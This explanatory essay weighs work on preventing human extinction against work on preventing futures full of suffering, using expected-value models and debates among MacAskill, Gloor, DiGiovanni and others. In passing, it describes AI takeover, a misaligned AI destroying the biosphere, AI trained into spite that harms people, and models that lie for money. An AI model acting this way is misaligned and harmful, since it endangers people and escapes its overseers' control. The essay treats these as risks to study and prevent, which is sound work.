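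| How value adds up | Calculation | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000,000 − 1,000 | 999,000 |
| No limits, but bad counts 1,000 times as much | 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Added together, then limited to 100 | 999,000, reduced to 100 | 100 |
| Good and bad each limited to 100 | 100 − 100 | 0 |
| Only good limited to 100 | 100 − 1,000 | −900 |

The threats make almost no difference in the first row and none in the third. In the fourth, they cancel everything good, because the good had already reached its limit and the bad has grown to match it. In the last row, a future with a thousand times as much good as bad is much worse than a lifeless world. The effect in the second row could also arise if suffering took far fewer resources to produce than happiness.

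Anyone who finds the last row absurd has a reason to reject the view of value behind it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are very uncertain which view is correct. Since most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice. They aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, because those who expect to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

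### Harm as a by-product

Persson and Savulescu think people will do most of their harm while pursuing other goals. People care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, so they may accept a large harm to others for a small benefit to their own side. A government might use nuclear weapons to gain power, without any interest in the deaths. A mistake with such weapons could also kill billions.

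They also point out a gap in MacAskill's argument. Even if the best possible future is more likely than the worst, a moderately bad one could be more likely than either. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a future worth +100, a 0.1% chance of one worth −100, a 60% chance of one worth −5, and a 37.9% chance of one worth +1. The best future is 20 times as likely as the worst, but the average is about −0.7. Swapping the chances of the −5 and +1 futures would raise the average to about +0.6. The average therefore depends heavily on how often people cause moderate suffering that they don't particularly want.

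MacAskill finds it hard to see how a universe full of misery could arise unless someone was trying to create one. Persson and Savulescu answer that it could result from mistakes and side effects. Their main examples don't quite support this, because a nuclear war or a ruined ecosystem would mostly destroy things of value, and the survivors' misery wouldn't spread beyond Earth. Factory farming and an indifferent AI whose workers suffer are better examples, because in both, someone or something keeps a process that causes suffering going for the sake of what it produces.

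When benefits and harms add up, having more people aim at good can make up for good being harder to do. Suppose a million people try to do some lasting good each year and one in 10,000 succeeds, while 100 people try to do an equal amount of lasting harm and one in ten succeeds. An attempt at harm is then 1,000 times as likely to succeed, but there are still 100 benefits for every 10 harms. This is roughly why medicine can keep improving even though some people commit arson. But if one of those ten harms kills everyone, the 100 benefits are lost too.

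Lasting suffering needs a lasting cause, which gives other people time to end it. Whether they succeed depends partly on whether the suffering is a side effect or the goal. A farmer who could make the same meat more cheaply without animals would have no reason to keep them in pain, but no painless substitute would satisfy a ruler who wants his enemies to suffer forever.

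## Choosing between preventing lost value and preventing active disvalue

People who want to improve the long-term future have limited time and money, so they have to choose which outcomes to try to prevent. Human extinction would be an enormous loss of value. A future full of torment would be worse, but it seems much less likely. The choice between them depends on how much worse the torment would be and how much anyone can change the odds of each.

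### A model with three outcomes

Suppose the future will be good (worth G on average), empty (worth 0) or terrible (worth −B). An effort that shifts probability from one outcome to another is worth the amount of probability shifted multiplied by the difference in value between the two outcomes. Shifting one percentage point of probability from an empty future to a good one is worth 0.01 × G, and shifting one point from a terrible future to an empty one is worth 0.01 × B.

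Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, good futures average 30, empty futures are worth 0, and terrible futures are worth −B. Suppose also that the probability of an empty future is 20%, of a terrible one 0.5%, and of a good one 79.5%. Cutting the risk of an empty future by a tenth moves 2 percentage points to good futures, a gain of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. Cutting the risk of a terrible future by a tenth moves only 0.05 percentage points. If the averted terrible futures are replaced by ones worth 0, the gain is 0.0005 × B, so B would have to be 1,200 for the two gains to be equal.

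A terrible future would then be 12 times as bad as the best future is good. Someone who believed this would prefer a lifeless world to a gamble between the two futures unless the chance of the best one was above 92%. The belief could rest on the resources needed to produce happiness and suffering, on their moral weight, or on both. It matters much less whether the averted cases end at zero or in a good future, since the break-even value of B is 1,170 if they end in a good future.

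If both efforts reduce their risks by the same fraction, the break-even value is G times the probability of an empty future, divided by the probability of a terrible future.

| Change to the example | Break-even value of B |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| Empty futures have a probability of 2% | 120 |
| Terrible futures have a probability of 5% | 120 |
| Good futures average 5 | 200 |
| Good futures average 90 | 3,600 |
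| Probabilities of 2% and 5%, with good futures averaging 5 | 2 |

People's estimates of the probability of an empty future span a wider range than the table covers. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill guessed that there was a 1–5% chance of reaching a point this century after which all intelligent life from Earth would die out. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated that misaligned AI has about a 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere unless governments enforce a moratorium. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value is 60 if the probability of an empty future is 1%, and 5,400 if it is 90%.

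Part of that gap comes from disagreement about whether a future without humans would contain any conscious beings. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would survive human extinction. MacAskill thinks it at least 80% likely that such a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs, whose lives could be good or bad. Colbourn expects the AI to be unconscious, which would make its civilisation worth nothing however long it lasted.

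### Causing an outcome and preventing it

How easy an outcome is to cause doesn't determine how easy it is to prevent. Suppose a terrible future needs three independent conditions, each with a 17% chance, so that all three hold about 0.5% of the time. Halving the chance of any one condition halves the risk. Now suppose any one of three independent causes could lead to extinction, and each has a 7% chance, for a total of about 20%. Halving one of those chances lowers the total only to about 17%.

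The terrible future is less likely than extinction and proportionally easier to prevent. But work on extinction removes 3 percentage points of risk, compared with a quarter of a point for work on the terrible future.

Gloor doubts that terrible futures depend on a single chain of conditions. War, indifference, sadism and economic competition could each lead to suffering on a vast scale, so preventing one of them would leave the others. If he is right, terrible futures are more likely than any single scenario suggests, and harder to prevent.

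The amount of work that other people are doing matters too. The US government values reducing the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. MacAskill calculates that at that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he takes the figure as evidence that people want safety and will spend more on it as the dangers become obvious. Tremlett, the symposium's host, objected that departments use the $10 million figure to compare small investments, so it may not apply to the end of a country.

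MacAskill expects people to be much less interested in improving the futures in which intelligent life survives than in preventing extinction, and they are probably less interested in preventing terrible futures too. Suppose people spend $1 billion a year on preventing extinction and $10 million on preventing terrible futures, and that each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the risk. Another $10 million would double the smaller budget but add only 1% to the larger one. The break-even value of B then falls from 1,200 to about 18, so the money should go to preventing terrible futures even if a terrible future would be much less bad than the best future is good.

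That calculation holds only if there is useful work to fund. A field may be small because nobody knows what to do, in which case its first $10 million could achieve nothing. MacAskill replies that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade earlier but became practical after years of basic research. This is a reason to fund some exploratory research, but other neglected problems may not turn out the same way.

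### Bostrom's rule and a reply

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who want the greatest total welfare, and who don't mind taking risks to get it, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

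Maxipok works well if almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough might approach the best path over time. If every surviving civilisation did this, little would be left to improve except the chance of survival. The rule is also practical because governments that disagree about most other things can still agree to avoid human extinction.

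MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid one. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the actor wastes the time or money:

change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

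In one example, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future by 4, but someone following Maxipok would still support it.

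A rule of thumb only has to give better answers than other rules people could realistically follow, so one invented case doesn't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi therefore also argue that real futures don't fall into two categories. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Groups might also settle different parts of space and keep them permanently, because star systems could be easy to defend. The future's value could lie anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on how much territory each group held.

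The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this reply in Tremlett's symposium, because extinction is permanent but a change in values or institutions may fade within a few centuries unless something locks it in. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely or keep a ruler alive. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

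Another defence of Maxipok is that value has an upper limit. If 100 billion people were living wonderful, free lives in our solar system, few of us would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better, so perhaps that world is already close to the limit. If most surviving civilisations become this good, survival is nearly all that matters.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. A civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems. If paradise in one system is close to the best possible and worth 1, a hell in all of them could be worth about −10²². Even a 1 in 10²² chance of that hell would cancel the value of a guaranteed paradise. A limit on goodness but not on badness therefore gives people a reason to fear survival, and doesn't support Maxipok.

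The rule has another weakness in the three-outcome model, where empty and terrible futures both count as existential catastrophes. Suppose an action turned every terrible future into an empty one. With B at 1,200, the action would be worth 0.005 × 1,200 = 6, or ten times as much as cutting the risk of an empty future by a tenth. But someone following Maxipok would see no benefit, because the probability of an OK outcome would not change.

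MacAskill and Assadi's formula leaves out the same benefit, because neither *P* nor *K* changes. It needs an extra term for how bad the catastrophes are: (1 − *P*ₓ) × (*L*ₓ − *L*_b), where *L* is the average value of the future after an existential catastrophe. They recognise elsewhere, though, that the best action might be to make some very bad futures less bad.

### Whether survival is good on balance

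The original example assumed that everyone saved from extinction gets a good future. If they instead face the same odds as other survivors, 0.5 of every 80 averted cases would turn out terrible. Preventing extinction is then worth a little less, and the break-even value of B falls from 1,200 to about 950.

Survival has a negative expected value only if B is above 4,770, since 0.795 × 30 = 0.005 × 4,770. Someone who puts B at 2,000 should therefore work on preventing terrible futures first and still hope that humanity survives.

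Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that human survival is good in expectation. They think our descendants will know more, have more time to think about ethics, and tend to use their technology in ways we would approve of after reflection. If humans died out, some other species might settle space and treat its inhabitants worse. Surviving humans might also rescue beings who are suffering elsewhere. Work to prevent extinction also tends to encourage international cooperation and to prevent smaller catastrophes that could leave the survivors with crueller values.

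DiGiovanni disputes both the ethics and the forecasts. The argument under dispute counts happiness and suffering equally, so enough mild happiness can make up for any amount of agony. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with lives worth +100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. Another has 10 billion people in torment at −100 each and 3 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. The second world's total is 2 trillion, so it counts as better. DiGiovanni thinks this is implausible enough to justify taking seriously the view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

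If no happiness can outweigh one case of extreme suffering, then a single such case makes an otherwise perfect galaxy worse than an empty one, which is also hard to accept. DiGiovanni acknowledges that every theory in this area has some very counterintuitive result, and argues for giving suffering-focused views substantial weight without being certain of them.

We can test the forecasts separately from the ethics. Suppose human settlement of space would be bad, and settlement by another species would be *x* times as bad. If the chance that another species takes our place is *p*, human survival reduces the expected harm only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. With a one in four chance of replacement, settlement by the other species would have to be more than four times as bad. DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence that it would be, since we know of only one species that might settle space.

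The case for rescuing other beings also relies on an estimate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on the opposite goals. DiGiovanni thinks 10 times is the most anyone should assume, partly because well-meaning people may spread life that suffers. If the ratio were 10 and the rest of the estimate stayed the same, human survival would create more suffering than it relieved.

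A small probability of spreading wild animal suffering can matter a lot. If humans survive, they might one day end the suffering of animals on Earth. But if there is even a one in a million chance that they fill a million planets with wildlife, the expected number of planets with suffering wildlife is still one. This calculation depends heavily on the size of the imagined disaster, so it is more a reason to discourage people from spreading wildlife through space than to doubt the value of survival.

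DiGiovanni warns people against trying to raise the risk of extinction, even if they think human survival is bad on balance. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values. They could also cause catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world, and anyone who made such an attempt would be ignoring the chance that their ethical views are wrong. DiGiovanni concludes that people with these concerns should work on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

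A common reply to such doubts is that humanity should survive first and decide later. If wiser descendants conclude that settling space would cause too much suffering, they can choose not to do it. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but that people overrate it. Suppose careful, compassionate people control 30 out of 100 possible futures, and five of the other 70 are terrible. Keeping the choice open helps in the 30 futures where someone would use it well, but those were unlikely to be terrible anyway. It doesn't help in the five terrible futures, because nobody with the power to stop the suffering wants to.

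### Suffering in otherwise good futures

Tyler John, a philosopher who advises philanthropists, said in the symposium that he tends to give s-risks a low priority because he thinks suffering will take up "a very small portion" of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less confident about extreme cases, since a universe devoted to pleasure struck him as only mildly appealing and one devoted to suffering as awful.

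Even if John is right about energy, suffering could still matter in futures that are good overall. Suppose each good future uses 0.1% of its resources to produce suffering, and a unit of resources produces 12 times as much disvalue as it could produce value. The suffering then subtracts 0.001 × 100 × 12 = 1.2 from each good future. Reducing that suffering by a tenth in all of them would be worth 0.795 × 0.12, or about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for cutting extinction risk by a tenth.

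If the ratio were 100 instead of 12, the same reduction would be worth about 0.8, more than the work on extinction. John's point about energy is therefore a good reason to give s-risks a low priority only for someone who also thinks the ratio is modest.

This kind of suffering also calls for different work, such as laws that protect digital minds, which could reduce it without making anyone's good future less likely. Gloor points out that almost everybody can support such measures, but hardly anyone would support preventing the suffering by preventing the whole future.

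### Comparing kinds of work

| Work | Main shift in probability | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| General AI alignment | From empty futures to good ones | More near misses, or cruel people in control |
| Separation from the worst outcomes | From terrible futures to empty ones | Less capable or less useful AI |
| Preventing spiteful dispositions | From terrible futures to empty or good ones | AI that gives in too easily |
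| Preventing threats | From terrible futures to good ones | Ideas that help people make threats |

**General alignment** work can prevent both extinction and the suffering that an indifferent AI might cause as a by-product. But it could turn some empty futures into near misses. Suppose a share *s* of the futures it keeps from being empty turn out terrible and the rest turn out good. The benefit disappears when (1 − *s*) × 30 = *s* × B, which happens at a share of 2.4% if B is 1,200 and 23% if B is 100.

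Gloor thinks alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, and strongly positive when researchers take care to avoid the worst failures. He favours systems that let people correct them, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that early systems shouldn't try to represent human values completely. He is more confident about policies that prevent an AI arms race, because hurried developers are more likely to make every kind of mistake.

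One participant in the symposium, OscarD, found it surprisingly hard to name AI work that would only help prevent extinction or only improve futures in which we survive. A slower and more careful transition to advanced AI should make both extinction and bad surviving futures less likely. Priorities differ more in some areas. Work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems looks especially good to someone focused on extinction, while work on the rights of digital minds looks better to someone focused on how the future goes.

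**Separation** measures, such as checking for sign errors or leaving the worst outcomes out of an AI's objective, are worthwhile mainly when they take little effort. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic sign error is one in a million and B is 1,200. Eliminating it would be worth 0.0012, the same as cutting the risk of an empty future by 0.004 percentage points. That would justify a few days of extra testing but not a decade of research. The measure would also not be worthwhile if it made an AI project noticeably more likely to fail in ordinary ways.

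**Spiteful dispositions** are tendencies to accept a loss to make someone else worse off. They could arise if developers trained AI systems in contests where only relative success counted. Suppose a system's score is its own points minus its rival's. Giving up one point to destroy two of the rival's raises that score by one, so training would reinforce such trades. If the system later treated people the same way, it might harm them when it had nothing else to gain.

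Developers could avoid this by rewarding systems only for their own points, and could test whether a trained system will accept a loss to hurt others. Weakening the internal features behind emergent misalignment might also help. But a general test of bad behaviour could miss spite, since a model may lie for money without being willing to lose money to cause pain.

Alignment alone can't solve the problem of threats, because an AI that cares about people gives others a reason to threaten those people. Gloor therefore recommends research on bargaining between AI systems. One idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, which is an extra, harmless thing to care about. For example, developers could build a negotiator that responded to a threat against a worthless token exactly as it would to a threat of torture. A blackmailer would gain as much by threatening the token, and nobody would suffer if the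 negotiation failed.

A surrogate goal works only if the blackmailer believes in it and has no separate wish to cause pain. It also doesn't stop the negotiator from losing resources by giving in. But it could make a failed negotiation much less terrible without changing either side's bargaining position, so more people might accept it than a ban on threats.

Work on nuclear war and pandemics is harder to place in the model. Gloor estimates an 80–90% chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. In that case, its effect on the long-term future would depend mostly on whether the rebuilt civilisation was kinder or crueller than ours. He guesses that it would be worse, which gives people concerned about suffering some reason to prevent such catastrophes too.

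### Disagreements about facts and about moral weight

Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* uses two numbers to separate factual disagreements from moral ones. A person's N-ratio is how many units of happiness they think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Their E-ratio is how many units of happiness they expect the future to contain for each unit of suffering. If their E-ratio is higher than their N-ratio, they should think the future is good on balance.

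Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena disagree about the future. Priya expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and requires only 10 to consider the future good, so she is an optimist. Tom expects the same future but requires 1,000. Lena requires 10 but expects only 5. Tom and Lena are both pessimists, but Tom disagrees with Priya about ethics, while Lena disagrees with her about facts. Good evidence that future people will treat digital minds well could change Lena's mind, but it would have to be far stronger to change Tom's.

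| Disagreement | Mostly about |
|---|---|
| How likely extinction is, and whether AI successors would be conscious | Facts |
| Whether anyone can lock in values or institutions this century | Facts |
| Whether another species would settle space in our place | Facts |
| How often alignment work leads to near misses | Facts |
| How much happiness makes up for extreme suffering | Moral weight |
| Whether goodness has an upper limit | Moral weight |
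| Whether creating happy people makes the world better | Moral weight |
| How close a typical surviving future comes to the best one | Both |

Gloor's disagreement with the optimists is largely moral. He thinks that people who give happiness and suffering similar weight are right to expect a good future. He estimates that preventing extreme suffering becomes the priority for someone who considers it roughly 100 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times to be on the safe side. DiGiovanni's disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz is both moral and empirical, since he rejects their equal weighting of happiness and suffering and expects more suffering than they do.

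Whether creating happy people counts as good can affect the result even more than the weight given to suffering. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, is nearly certain that creating people is not good in itself, though he thinks it can be bad to create people who suffer. On that view, if only 0.1% of the good future's value went to people already alive, G would fall from 30 to 0.03, and the break-even value of B would fall from 1,200 to 1.2.

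Someone unsure about moral weight might try averaging the possibilities. Suppose Sam thinks it equally likely that the terrible future is as bad as the best one is good, or that it is 100 times as bad. If Sam fixes the value of the best future at 100 under both views, the badness of the terrible future, B, is either 100 or 10,000. The average is 5,050, well above the break-even value of 1,200, so Sam should work on preventing terrible futures.

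But Sam could just as well fix the terrible future at −100 under both views. The best future is then worth either 100 or 1, for an average of 50.5, and good futures are worth 30% of that, or about 15. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth gains 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and cutting the risk of a terrible future by a tenth gains 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05. Sam's beliefs haven't changed, but preventing extinction now gains more. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists both ways of comparing moral views, along with several others, and notes that philosophers disagree about which is correct.
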